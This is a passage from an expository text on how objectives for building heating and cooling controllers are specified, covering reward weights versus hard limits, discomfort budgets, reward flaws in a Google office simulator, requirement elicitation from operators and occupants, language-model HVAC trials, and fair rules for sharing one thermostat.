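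Changing the weight between about 0.05 and 0.4 had a large effect on both energy use and comfort. When the weight rose from 0.375 to 2, discomfort under both learners fell by a factor of about seven, while energy use rose by only 5% for one and 9% for the other.

None of the hard controllers always kept the house inside the band. A run could begin with the house already outside it, and the controller had no cooling to bring down the temperature of an overheated house. No sequence of actions made c_k zero at every step, so the hard problem had no solution, and MPC fell back on its penalty of 1,000. In RL, the discomfort limit d was zero and discomfort cannot be negative, so the multiplier could only rise, and it reached its ceiling of 100 in every training run. Both "hard" versions were therefore soft versions with very large weights. DDPG with an ordinary weight of 100 left less discomfort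 than DDPG with the multiplier.

Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. At a weight of 2, the three algorithms were within 2% of one another in energy use. Switching from that weight to the hard version added 7% for MPC and 30 to 33% for the learners. The conclusion is fair for soft controllers with a high weight, but the learners' increase depends on the ceiling of 100, which the researchers chose. The algorithms also differed widely among the hard controllers, where the learners used about a fifth more energy than MPC and still left more discomfort. MPC had advantages in that comparison, including exact forecasts of the heat the family would give off. The study covers only one house in one climate.

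### What the last Kelvin-hour costs

The marginal cost of comfort is the extra energy used in moving from one weight to the next, divided by the discomfort avoided. Liebeskind and colleagues found values from 0.0004 to 0.39 kWh per square metre for each Kelvin-hour avoided. For the 192 m² house, that is 0.08 to 75 kWh per Kelvin-hour, or about two cents to €22 if electricity costs €0.30 per kWh. At a weight of 2, MPC uses 75 kWh to heat the whole house for two and a half days.

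The upper figure is uncertain. It comes from DDPG's move from a weight of 2 to the hard version, which avoided only 1.6 Kelvin-hours on average, while results from different training runs of the same controller had a standard deviation of about 6. The same move took 13 kWh per Kelvin-hour avoided with MPC and 25 with SAC. Even 13 kWh is more than 150 times the lowest figure, so a household that demands zero discomfort uses far more energy per Kelvin-hour to remove the last of it.

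### Where designers get their weights

Most designers choose weights by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite E. Togashi's 2025 review, *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control*, which found 68 reward structures in 79 studies, with weights chosen this way. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) also cites the review as finding that most of these reward structures fit one problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates.

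A weight has no natural meaning, so it is reasonable for a designer to choose one by trial and error, running the controller with several weights and keeping the one that produces temperatures that seem right. The designer's judgement about which temperatures are right is a value judgement, but usually only the weight gets written down. An engineer who later moves the controller to a draughtier building will copy the weight and get different temperatures.

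The meaning of a weight also depends on the units of the term it multiplies. The default reward in *SINERGYM* (2024), another building simulator, puts a weight of ω on energy and 1 − ω on discomfort. It also multiplies power and temperature by separate scaling constants, so changing either constant changes the balance between energy and discomfort even if ω stays the same.

Zaregarizi and Yavari tested something similar by keeping the weights at 0.6 for energy, 0.2 for comfort and 0.2 for the grid while they changed the definition of comfort. In simulations of five homes, replacing a temperature penalty with Fanger's predicted mean vote moved the daily peak in demand from 4% below that of a rule-based controller to 6% above it. This shows that a weight of 0.2 for comfort is an incomplete specification unless comfort is also defined. The trial is weak evidence about which definition is better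 for people, because the simulator did not provide indoor temperatures and the researchers used outdoor temperatures in Fanger's formula instead.

Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, let the weights vary with the outdoor temperature. In the same Brussels house, they report results comparable with MPC. Varying the weights helps because a fixed weight produces different amounts of comfort in different weather. But it also suggests that the designers already had a level of comfort in mind and were adjusting the weights to reach it, in which case they could have specified that level directly.

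### A reward that can pay for a cold office

Google's sbsim is an open simulator of a two-storey office in Mountain View, California, on which researchers train RL controllers. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (2024), which describes it, says that the weights in its reward "represent operator preferences". The default values, as Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, give them, are:

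r = 0.2·p − 0.4·e − 0.4·g

The comfort term p runs from −1 at worst to 0 when every occupied zone is inside its band, so it is 0 at any temperature when nobody is in the building. The other two terms, e and g, are energy cost and carbon emissions, each as a share of the maximum possible.

On a cold morning, keeping everyone comfortable might require 40% of the maximum energy cost and carbon, giving a reward of 0 − 0.16 − 0.16 = −0.32. If the controller turned the heating down until both were at 10%, and the office became as uncomfortable as the formula can register, the reward would be −0.2 − 0.04 − 0.04 = −0.28. Because this reward is higher, training would push the controller towards the cold office.

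More generally, let x be the loss of comfort, from 0 to 1, and suppose energy cost and carbon each fall by a fraction y of their maximums. Turning the heating down raises the reward whenever 0.8y > 0.2x, or y > x/4. Abandoning comfort altogether (x = 1) therefore raises the reward if it cuts energy cost and carbon by more than a quarter of their maximums. This comparison assumes steady conditions. Including the time a building takes to cool would make turning the heating down look even better at first.

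Google's *Reward Functions* documentation assumes that people work less productively in a zone outside its band, and it prices the lost productivity in dollars per hour. But the formula then divides this loss by the maximum productivity of everyone present, so if all the occupants are equally cold, the number of people and the value of their time cancel out. One cold person alone in the building produces the same p as 125 equally cold people, and the same energy saving is enough to outweigh the discomfort in either case.

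Li and Zhang's trained controller nevertheless produced no comfort violations. It ran the building for $37.18 a day, against $41.27 for the ordinary schedule. The researchers also tested a policy that held both setpoints at their lowest values all day, which cost $35.51 and produced no violations either. The test day was in a mild July, with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C, and the building stayed comfortable without active heating. Comfort and energy never conflicted, so the test could not show how the controller would balance them if they did, or whether its weights are safe. A January day somewhere colder would be a better test.

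Li and Zhang also found a hidden weight in the software. An RL controller discounts later rewards, and here the software multiplied two discount factors, giving 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 per five-minute step. At 4 a.m., a comfort penalty due at 7 a.m. is 36 steps away and counts for 0.891³⁶, or under 2%, of its full value. With 0.99 alone, it would count for about 70%. The energy used to warm the building before people arrive counts in full, so the controller gains little by preheating. When the researchers corrected the discount and doubled the comfort weight to 0.4, the controller preheated the building, and the daily cost rose to $38.49.

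### A better weight, and what it still left out

*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer competition that uses the same simulator but a different reward. Comfort has a weight of 0.6, and energy cost and carbon have weights of 0.2 each. The comfort penalty no longer levels off. It grows linearly up to 5 °C outside the band and quadratically beyond that, "so abandoning comfort is never free". If the terms had kept their old scale, the new weights would have moved the break-even point from y = x/4 to y = 1.5x, and no energy saving could have offset a total loss of comfort.

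The penalty is still zero when the building is empty. Shieh and Fu (2026), in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, entered a controller that performed well and then measured how cold it let empty buildings get. In their coldest simulated scenario, one zone fell to −30.3 °C, and 19% of all readings across zones and times were below freezing. Pipes would burst in a real building at those temperatures, but the simulator does not model freezing. The controller had no frost protection because the score gave no credit for it. Adding a target of 5 °C for empty zones worsened the score by only 0.7% to 5.1%, depending on the set of test buildings.

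The same controller switches the fans off at 18:55 because the building is scored as empty by the end of that step. Shieh and Fu point out that if a building lets people stay later, the controller will switch the fans off while someone is still there. Raising the comfort weight would not help, because the weight is multiplied by zero when the building is scored as empty.

Goldfeder and colleagues did protect one value with a limit. The simulator keeps every zone's damper at least 10% open, and it caps recirculated air at 70% while a fan is running. They explain that this prevents competitors from saving energy by shutting off the air. The controller has no action that breaks this rule, whatever the weight on energy. But the rule only covers systems that are switched on, and a controller may switch off a whole air handler, as the 18:55 trick shows.

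### Stating the tolerated discomfort directly

In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) let the user specify an amount of discomfort instead of a weight. The budget α is the average number of Kelvin-hours allowed per quarter-hour step. A budget of 0.02 lets the temperature fall outside the comfort band by an average of 0.08 °C, or 1.9 Kelvin-hours a day.

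The controller keeps a running account:

η(t) = η(t−1) + K · (α − v(t))

Here v(t) is the discomfort in the latest step and K is a fixed gain of 0.25. When the house has been more comfortable than the budget requires, η grows and the controller widens the comfort band it plans with, up to a cap. When discomfort has exceeded the budget, the controller plans with a band slightly narrower than the real one. This resembles the search for a Lagrange multiplier, except that it adjusts the band instead of the multiplier and continues while people live in the house.

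In the Brussels test case, discomfort budgets of 0.02 and 0.05 produced average discomfort of 0.0198 and 0.0496. Discomfort stayed close to the budget with four different prediction models, and clearly missed it only when a loose budget was combined with the worst sensor noise and weather forecasts. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 cut energy use by only 0.08 kWh per square metre over two weeks, or roughly 0.4 kWh for each extra Kelvin-hour of discomfort. A household that saw that figure might well choose the smaller budget.

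Shi and Jones then ran the controller in an occupied house in Switzerland, for six days at each of three budgets. The runs with budgets of 0.015 and 0.030 ended at 0.0145 and 0.0278. The run with a budget of 0.050 ended at 0.0284, because the weather was too mild for the house to get colder. For comparison, they ran an ordinary soft MPC at weights of 50, 5 and 1, which produced 0.0057, 0.0155 and 0.0537. This was a sensible range of outcomes, but nobody could have predicted them from the weights. The trial can't show how much energy the budgets saved, since each run had different weather, and the heat pump's normal controller kept the house closer to its band than any of the budgets did.

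An average doesn't show when discomfort happens. In the Brussels case, the band widens to 16–30 °C while the family is out, so those hours add almost no discomfort and the controller can use the leftover budget when people come home. A budget of 0.05 corresponds to an average of 0.2 °C over the whole day, but if all the discomfort falls in the 11 hours the family is home on a weekday, the average for those hours is about 0.44 °C. Counting only occupied hours would fix this. The cap also helps, because it stops the controller from deliberately widening the band by more than 1 °C in the simulations or 0.5 °C in the Swiss house. A user of this method therefore sets two limits, one on total discomfort and one on how far the band may widen.

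### When no action satisfies every limit

The best argument for limits is that people can understand and check them. A tenant can agree to "never below 18 °C while someone is home" and check it with a thermometer. A weight can't be checked this way, and the controller that left the Brussels house unheated would pass verification because it did exactly what its weight of 0.02 specified. A limit also stays the same when prices change. If the price of electricity doubles, a controller that minimises the bill plus a fixed penalty for cold will let people get colder, although their need for warmth hasn't changed.

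The argument for weights is that every limit places a burden on someone. Under a limit of zero discomfort, the Brussels controllers used 13 kWh or more to avoid a single Kelvin-hour of discomfort. Few families would choose that if they saw the bill, and people living near the power station might object too. A limit is also a crude measure of harm. It counts 20.9 °C as a failure and 21.0 °C as a success, although nobody can feel the difference, and it counts a temperature well inside the band as no better than one at the edge.

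A Lagrange multiplier partly addresses the complaint about energy use by showing the operator how much energy a small change in the limit would save or require. If the multiplier is 13 kWh per Kelvin-hour, the occupants can decide whether to relax the limit. With a weight, they would have to start from the trade-off between energy and comfort and infer the resulting comfort.

Weights have a stronger advantage when the limits conflict. Suppose a classroom's chiller is too small for a very hot afternoon. The specification requires a certain flow of outdoor air and a temperature of no more than 26 °C, but the room reaches 28 °C with the full airflow and stays at 26 °C only with half of it. A controller that treats both requirements as hard limits has no acceptable action, and its software returns an error. A controller that uses weights always returns an answer. If it adds a penalty of a for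 each degree above 26 °C and b for each tenth of the required air that is missing, the penalty is 2a for full airflow and 5b for half, so it chooses half whenever 2a is greater than 5b.

That answer may be wrong, though, and nobody in the classroom would know that the controller had made a trade-off. Whoever set a and b chose between heat and infection, perhaps while thinking about an ordinary day on which both penalties were zero. The exact penalty has the same problem, because it finds the plan with the smallest total violation, and adding degrees to litres of air per second requires an exchange rate between them.

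Designers can instead rank the limits. The controller meets the air requirement first and then gets as close to 26 °C as it can, which gives full ventilation at 28 °C. A ranking needs no exchange rate between heat and air, and it fits on one line of a specification. But the controller will accept any amount of heat to gain slightly more fresh air, so the ranking needs a limit on dangerous heat, such as a maximum of 32 °C, above the air requirement.

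On balance, a limit expresses a value better than a price does when people can name a threshold that should hold whatever it costs, as with fresh air, frost and dangerous heat. Ordinary comfort suits a price or a Kelvin-hour budget, because people accept a slightly cool room to save money. But a limit on a result, such as a temperature, is incomplete until somebody specifies what happens when the controller can't meet it. Limits on actions, like the 10% damper opening, rarely have this problem, since the controller can nearly always obey them. For the classroom, the specification should also name a person whom the system alerts when no plan meets every limit, because that person can move the class to a cooler room and the controller can't.

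## Getting requirements from operators and occupants

The specification for the overheated classroom needed an airflow, two temperature limits, an order of priority and the name of somebody to alert. A controller cannot supply any of these. Designers get them through elicitation, which turns people's knowledge and wishes into a list of requirements, each stating one thing the system must do or avoid. Operators know what the equipment can withstand and which rooms cause trouble, while occupants know how the rooms feel. Designers use different methods with the two groups, and most of these methods capture some people's wishes much better than others'.

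### What people say, what they do and what they would accept

A stated preference is what someone says they want. A revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests they want. A reflective preference is what they would accept if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think.

Suppose an office worker writes to the facility manager that the room is freezing and should be at 25 °C. When she has the thermostat to herself, she sets it to 23 °C. A technician then finds a ceiling vent blowing onto her desk, and after he redirects it, she is comfortable at 22 °C. A controller that acted on her message would have overheated her colleagues, and one that copied her thermostat setting would have used extra energy to compensate for a badly aimed vent.

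In their review of language models in buildings, Neubauer and colleagues warn that questionnaire answers about adjusting comfort preferences do not reliably predict what people do in real buildings over time. Behaviour isn't necessarily a better guide to what people want, because it also depends on what they can afford, which controls they are allowed to use, and habit.

Occupants sometimes request something that conflicts with their own goal because they don't know what the building is doing. The University of California, Davis, runs an app called TherMOOstat, through which people on campus report that they are too hot or too cold. *TherMOOstat Resources*, the university's guide for other campuses, describes a user who complained that air conditioning was unnecessary so early on a cold morning. Users who wrote such comments thought the university was wasting energy, but the building was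 bringing in cool outdoor air to save energy. Switching it off as the user wanted would have defeated the user's aim of reducing waste.

A designer can best approximate a reflective preference by explaining the consequences of a setting, letting people live with it for a while, and asking them again, because no sensor or survey measures such a preference directly.

### Two cooling plants and their managers

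DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane had to get requirements from operators when they tested an RL controller on two working cooling plants. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trials. The controller is now mainly of historical interest, but the paper explains in unusual detail how engineers and managers wrote its rules.

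One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each plant chilled water, pumped it to the buildings to cool the air, and released the heat outdoors through cooling towers. Trane's existing controller ran the plants on hand-written rules. The new controller's only objective was to use less energy, so anything else people valued had to be written as a limit.

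Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the relevant sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. The software took the networks' average prediction for each reading, added a margin for their disagreement, and discarded every combination that would cross a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain one to learn from the result.

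The two controllers alternated daily for about three months at each site. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The new controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the old controller before the trials, so the saving at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the new controller saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high.

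The paper reports that occupants were as comfortable as before, and its evidence is that the controller stayed within the managers' limits. It reports no comfort votes from occupants. Checking the controller against those limits is verification, as defined earlier, and it supports a claim about comfort only if the managers chose the right limits.

### Why managers can spot a violation but not list the rules

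The engineers and managers ended up with 59 limits on actions and 24 on observations. A limit on an action might cap a chiller's setpoint at 42 °F (5.6 °C). A limit on an observation might require the water leaving the plant to stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), a temperature that depends on the weather and the equipment as well as on the actions taken.

Some of the rules were complicated. One had this form:

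t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either sensor readings or values that the manager chose. The formula can be read as a limit on water temperature that falls as the weather gets warmer. For example, if o₁ is the outdoor temperature and the other values, invented here and given in °C, are l₁ = 10, h₁ = 6, l₂ = 15, h₂ = 25 and h₃ = 12, the water may reach 12 °C when it is 10 °C outside, 11 °C when it is 20 °C outside, and 9 °C when it is 30 °C outside. A manager might express the idea as "colder water on hot days", but the software also needs settings for where the slope starts and stops, how much leeway to allow, and the highest temperature permitted in any weather.

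Luo and colleagues found that managers could easily tell whether a particular situation broke a rule but could not list all the rules in advance, partly because there were so many possible situations. Even with only four values for each continuous setting, there were about ten million combinations. A manager who judged one combination every second, day and night, would need almost four months to cover a single state of the weather and the building.

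The managers' experience also leaves gaps. The old controller followed fixed rules and kept many settings the same, so the managers had never seen most of the combinations that the new one could try, and had no reason to form an opinion about them. An optimiser searches all of these combinations, including those nobody has thought to write a rule for.

The managers would tolerate small violations of the limits on observations, which suggests a soft constraint that penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, but the engineers found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". This is understandable, since running a plant gives people no practice at deciding how many kilowatt-hours a degree of water temperature is worth. The engineers therefore relied on filtering by predicted violations and adjusted the limits by hand when the results looked wrong.

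The engineers found mistakes in the list in two ways. At some steps, the filtering left no combination of settings, because rules that seemed reasonable one at a time conflicted when applied together. The engineers had to find the conflicting rules and ask which of them the plant really needed. They also compared the two controllers' decisions, and several times found the old controller taking an action that the rules forbade for the new one. Some limits on observations were so tight that both controllers broke them.

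When an existing controller breaks a new rule, either the rule is too strict or the plant has been running badly without anyone noticing. The comparison doesn't show which, so somebody who understands the equipment has to decide. In these trials, the engineers worked with Trane to relax the limits. The old controller stayed available, which made an incomplete list of rules less dangerous. It took over automatically if the new one found no permitted action or broke a limit by too much, and Trane then had to use a manual switch to restart the trial.

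### Turning expert knowledge into tests

The engineers also asked experts how the plant responds to changes, and used the answers to test the neural networks. They needed these tests because the old controller's records contained so little variation. A network could predict energy use well from the weather and the load while ignoring the settings, and such a network was useless for choosing them.

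The engineers ended up with a few dozen expected relationships, which they based on experts' knowledge and checked against the plant's data. For example, at a load of 200 tons of cooling (about 700 kW), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. In each "model unit test", the engineers took a recorded moment, changed one setting, such as a chiller's temperature from 42 °F to 42.5 °F, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. They averaged the errors into one score, which became their main criterion for deploying a new model. They accepted less accurate predictions overall in return for a model that correctly predicted the effects of control actions.

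A rule can still fail if the sensor it names is inaccurate. At times the controller tried to keep the plant's supply water at its 45 °F limit. The sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, so the controller set the chiller to 47 °F to get a reading of 45 °F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful discovery, and it was one if the chiller's sensor was faulty. But if the pipe sensor was reading low, the water was too warm even though the controller met the written limit.

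Interviewing operators captures occupants' wishes only at second hand. A clinic patient who was too warm but never complained, or a visitor who came to the shops for half an hour, could influence the controller only if a manager's limit happened to protect them.

Operators' habits can also look like requirements. The old controller used a fixed temperature for the water returning from the cooling towers. If the managers had listed that temperature as a rule because the plant had always run that way, the new controller could not have made one of its improvements, which was to work the towers harder so that the chillers used less power.

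### Votes from a campus app

TherMOOstat collects feedback about temperature directly from occupants. *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing* (Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues, 2017) describes its first 23 months. Students and staff specified a building and room, chose "Hot", "Warm", "Perfect", "Chilly" or "Cold", and could add a comment. Votes did not change the temperature automatically. Facilities staff compared each vote with the room's temperature, setpoint, airflow and valve positions, and then changed the programming, sent a technician or explained the situation to the voter.

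The votes revealed faults that the building automation system had not flagged. In one basement classroom, 31 people sent 43 responses over 79 days. Staff found that three of the four boxes supplying air to the room were delivering too little, because somebody had programmed them incorrectly after a repair. About a dozen other votes led staff to valves or dampers stuck open or shut. Occupants of another room repeatedly complained of cold after an energy-saving programme. The automation system still controlled the room as a laboratory, although students were using it as a computer classroom. A check against the specification would have missed that fault, because the specification described the room as a laboratory.

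The votes are less useful for measuring how comfortable people are overall. In a survey of 46 users, 98% said they voted when uncomfortable and only 13% when comfortable. If 80% of a room's votes are "Hot", the share of occupants who are hot could be much lower. Comparisons between seasons are more informative. "Cold" and "Chilly" made up a larger share of votes in warmer quarters of the year, and "Hot" and "Warm" a larger share in cooler ones. A general tendency to complain would not produce this reversal, so the pattern is good evidence that the campus was cooling too much in warm weather and heating too much in cold weather.

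Missing votes were harder to interpret. The 12,000 votes came from more than 100 buildings, or about five per building per month. Sanguinetti and colleagues explain that software cannot determine whether votes are missing because the room is empty, the people in it are comfortable, or they don't use the app. Participation also fell over time. One user complained of getting no response at all, and another planned to stop voting if nothing changed. In the data, people who give up for these reasons look the same as people who are satisfied.

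The choice of channel affects who votes. Staff were 4% of those who voted through the student-oriented web portal, but 42% of those who used the later mobile version. A visiting lecturer or a parent at an open day would probably not know about either. Habit matters less here than with a thermostat, though 16% of surveyed users said they voted when they were bored. Counting people as well as votes helps, since 31 people are unlikely to all have the same habit.

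The programme also depended on staff time. In 2017, triage took the equivalent of one full-time employee. A later UC Davis guide describes a project manager who spends about 15% of his time on the programme and passes one problem to the technicians every two or three weeks. Sanguinetti and colleagues had no campus-wide measurement of energy savings. A version that changed setpoints automatically saved up to 30% in preliminary results, but only in the energy office's small building.

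### Working backwards from the thermostat

A thermostat already records what people do, so a designer can try to infer their preferences without asking. This general approach is called inverse reinforcement learning because it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The software usually assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, then finds the preferences that make the recorded choices most likely.

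An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a tenant's satisfaction at temperature T is

U = −(T − θ)² − pT

where θ is the temperature the tenant would choose if heating were free, and p is how much the tenant minds paying for each extra degree. The best setting is T = θ − p/2. If the tenant always chooses 20 °C, the software might conclude that θ is 20 and p is zero. But θ = 22 and p = 4 fit the record equally well. The first tenant likes 20 °C, while the second is cold and worried about the bill.

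A change in price can separate the two. If the price doubles, the best setting becomes θ − p. The tenant who likes 20 °C stays there, and the one who is economising goes down to 18 °C. Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a heating and cooling controller that uses real-time feedback from users and changing electricity prices. A system with both kinds of data could in principle tell the two tenants apart, but thermostat settings recorded at a constant price would not be enough.

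To infer preferences from silence, the software also needs to know how much effort a change takes. Ignoring the bill, suppose people touch the thermostat only when the gain in comfort, (T − θ)², is greater than their effort c. If c is 4 and nobody touches a thermostat set to 21 °C, the software can conclude only that θ is between 19 and 23. If it assumes that changing the setting takes no effort, it will wrongly conclude that θ is exactly 21. A visitor who can't find the thermostat, or a junior employee who feels unable to touch it, has a very large c, so their silence carries almost no information about θ.

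This matters most when a controller treats silence as permission to save energy. Sanguinetti and colleagues describe an earlier system that let the setpoint drift slowly towards the outdoor temperature until somebody reported discomfort. If reporting took an effort of 4, a person working alone would object once the temperature was 2 °C from their preference. If it took an effort of 16, they would wait until the difference was 4 °C. The system would therefore give the worst temperatures to the people least willing to complain. A fixed comfort band would limit the drift, but somebody would have to choose that band in another way.

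Habits are also easy to misread. Someone may turn the thermostat up to 25 °C every morning because the old boiler was slow and they believed a higher number would heat the room faster, then turn it down an hour later. Software that learns from the morning setting will start heating the room to 25 °C each morning, which this person never wanted. The controller could test for this by having the room at 22 °C when they arrive and recording whether they still turn it up. A thermostat history in which nothing varies has the same weakness as the old cooling controller's records, because it contains no evidence of what people would do under other conditions.

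### Requests in ordinary language

A vote or a thermostat change doesn't record the occupant's reason for it. In a written or spoken message, an occupant can explain that they are cold because a window won't shut, or that they need extra warmth only today because they are ill. TherMOOstat's staff found such comments extremely useful, but a person had to read each one. Language models can now read them and pass a request to a controller. Neubauer and colleagues describe a system that routes comfort requests in ordinary language to numerical models, though its developers have not yet connected it to live sensors.

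The main field evidence is *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 chose settings for seven heating and cooling units in a 322 m² office room in Yokohama. Thirty workers took part, with an average of 18.6 present each day. Every two hours, the model received the temperatures, current settings, estimated energy use, weather, earlier decisions, and the workers' feedback for each area on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). The researchers ran the model ten times and used its most common answer. People checked the settings and applied them by hand.

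In a second version, another model also described a map of the office showing temperatures and where people were. The baseline was the building's standard winter setting of 23 °C. The discomfort score below squares the feedback before averaging it, so a −1 and a +1 don't cancel out.

| Control | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 23 °C | 82.4 kWh | – | 1.180 | – |
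| Language model | 42.9 kWh | 47.9% | 0.869 | 26.4% |
| Language model with office map | 53.6 kWh | 35.0% | 0.874 | 25.9% |

After adjusting for outdoor temperature and the number of people present, Sawada and colleagues estimate that the language model alone saved 49.5 kWh a day (95% confidence interval 41.4 to 57.6), so weather does not explain the saving. The baseline explains more of it. It held a constant 23 °C, which is easy to improve on, while the model often chose 20 or 21 °C and switched units off once the room was warm. A lower setpoint and a simple shut-off rule might have saved nearly as much, but the trial did not test this. The workers may also have known when the new system was in use, which could have affected their votes.

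The trial is usually described as lasting about 7.5 weeks, but that includes a gap of more than two weeks, since it ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March. The language model worked without the map on 13 days. If the trial covered all 30 working days, the published averages imply that the baseline ran on about five of them.

The two versions also treated people who sent no feedback differently. The version without the map had the largest saving, but it had no way to detect people in areas without feedback and could switch off their heating. The discomfort score could not capture this harm because it counted only areas with feedback. With the map, the model kept a unit by the windows running at 20 °C because people were present, although they had not voted.

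*ThermoLLM* interprets the result differently, citing the trial as a sign that redundant information may make a language model's decisions worse, since the version with the map used more energy without improving measured comfort. But information about where people are is not redundant if it keeps the heating on for them. Some of the extra 10.7 kWh a day may have provided heating that someone needed but had not requested.

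Even the map could miss a visitor, because it located workers through Bluetooth signals from registered devices. The prompts also included the model's own earlier settings as examples, so the model could keep repeating a setting that it first chose for no good reason.

### Inconsistent answers, and who should confirm a requirement

In a preliminary test, the researchers gave GPT-4 four imaginary rooms at 19, 23, 25 and 20 °C and asked it to cool them towards 22 °C. Its answer assigned more cooling to the 19 °C room than to the 23 °C room. Only about 30% of attempts ranked the rooms consistently. The ranking became sensible when the researchers added a message from a person in the 19 °C room who rated their comfort as 5 out of 10. But GPT-4's reply to this person was that they felt cold and should move to the 25 °C room, although they had not said they were cold or willing to move.

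Newer models were steadier in some respects. Sawada and colleagues later gave the trial's records to several models released up to December 2024 and asked for a reason along with each temperature. A single answer from Gemini 2.0 was within half a degree of the average of ten ordinary runs 92% of the time, compared with 63% for OpenAI's o1. This measures whether a model's answers are consistent, which is necessary for a dependable controller but doesn't show that occupants would agree with the temperatures it chose.

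The researchers also asked three of the models to write a formula for the trade-off between comfort and energy on one day of the trial. All three recommended the same temperatures, but GPT-4o's formula put more weight on saving energy and Gemini 2.0's put more on comfort. An operator who asked for the system's priorities would have received different answers from different models, even though the settings were the same. A formula like this can serve as a specification only after someone has tested whether the system follows it.

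Neubauer and colleagues report similar inconsistency in another system, and warn that explanations can be persuasive but wrong. They classify none of the 66 studies in their review as ready for routine use, three as near-term and 63 as research only. Two of the near-term papers report the Yokohama trial, and the third is about organising building documents. A single reviewer made these classifications, so a few might change on a second reading. For systems that deal with occupants' comfort, Neubauer and colleagues call for a trial lasting at least one full heating or cooling season, to see whether preferences stay stable, and for a way to process personal data privately.

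Some researchers instead use language models to simulate occupants. A simulated occupant answers every question, even when real occupants don't, but its answers come from patterns in text, and nobody has calibrated them against what people in the room physically feel. Neubauer and colleagues place these simulations in the research-only group too. They might help a designer find gaps in a questionnaire before real people see it, but they can't show whether an occupant who says nothing is warm enough.

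It is safer to have a language model draft the requirement and leave the control to conventional software. If someone writes that they are always freezing on Monday mornings, the model could propose a minimum of 21 °C in their area on Mondays from eight to twelve, until the end of March. The sender would confirm that this is what they meant, and the operator would check that it is possible and doesn't break another rule. These checks would catch a misreading before it changed anyone's temperature, and the end date would stop a passing wish from becoming permanent. Visitors and people who never write would still need a comfort band and health limits that apply without a request.

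## Fair ways to set one temperature for several people

An operator may know what temperature everyone in a room wants but have only one thermostat to set. In the United States, an average of twelve people share each thermostat, and some zones hold 200, according to Nadine von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff's 2022 Munich doctoral thesis, *Rationale Management for Event-Based Arbitration of Thermal Quality in Shared Spaces*. Von Frankenberg und Ludwigsdorff adds that facility managers often pick the temperature that brings the fewest complaints, and that senior staff often use their rank to get the temperature they like.

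An aggregation rule replaces these habits with a formula that turns people's preferred temperatures, p₁, …, pₙ, into one setpoint T. The distance |T − pᵢ| between the setpoint and person i's preference serves as a measure of that person's discomfort. This measure assumes that a degree bothers everyone equally, which is false, but it makes the differences between rules easy to see.

### Five people, four rules

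Suppose that Anna prefers 20.5 °C, Bruno 22, Clara 22.5, David 23 and Edith 26.

The mean is the sum of the five numbers, 114, divided by five, which is 22.8 °C. The median is the middle number, Clara's 22.5. A trimmed mean drops the lowest and highest numbers and averages the rest, which gives (22 + 22.5 + 23)/3 = 22.5. The worst-off rule makes the largest distance as small as possible by setting the temperature halfway between the two extremes, at (20.5 + 26)/2 = 23.25.

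| Rule | Setpoint (°C) | Total distance (°C) | Largest distance (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.8 | 6.8 | 3.2 (Edith) |
| Median | 22.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 (Edith) |
| Trimmed mean | 22.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 (Edith) |
| Worst-off | 23.25 | 7.75 | 2.75 (Anna and Edith) |

Each rule reflects a different idea of fairness. The mean gives every degree equal weight, so someone whose preference is far from the others' shifts the result more than someone whose preference is close. The median weights people equally, however far apart their preferences are. At most half of them want it warmer than the median and at most half want it cooler, so no other temperature can beat it in a majority vote. For example, in a vote between 22.5 and 23.25, Anna, Bruno and Clara would outvote David and Edith.

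The trimmed mean treats extreme numbers as probable mistakes. That is sensible for five thermometers, one of which may be broken, but in an office it discards the preferences of the two people who are hardest to please. The worst-off rule uses only those two people's preferences, so Bruno, Clara and David could all change theirs by half a degree without moving the setpoint.

*Humans-in-the-Building* (2024) describes a rule that doesn't require anyone to state a number. Each person has a preferred temperature and a tolerance around it, and sends +1 when too cold, −1 when too hot and nothing when comfortable. The controller looks for temperatures at which the signals add up to zero. If all five people in the example tolerate one degree either way, any setpoint between 22 and 23 °C works, because Anna's −1 cancels Edith's +1 and the other three are comfortable. Like the median, this rule takes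 into account how many people want it warmer or cooler, but not by how many degrees.

### When Edith asks for 30 °C

Now suppose Edith still prefers 26 °C but reports 30 °C. The mean rises to 23.6 °C, which is closer to what she wants. The temperature under the worst-off rule rises to 25.25 °C, within a degree of her real preference, and leaves Anna 4.75 °C too warm. Although this rule is meant to protect the worst-off person, Anna is now worse off than anyone was under the four results based on honest reports.

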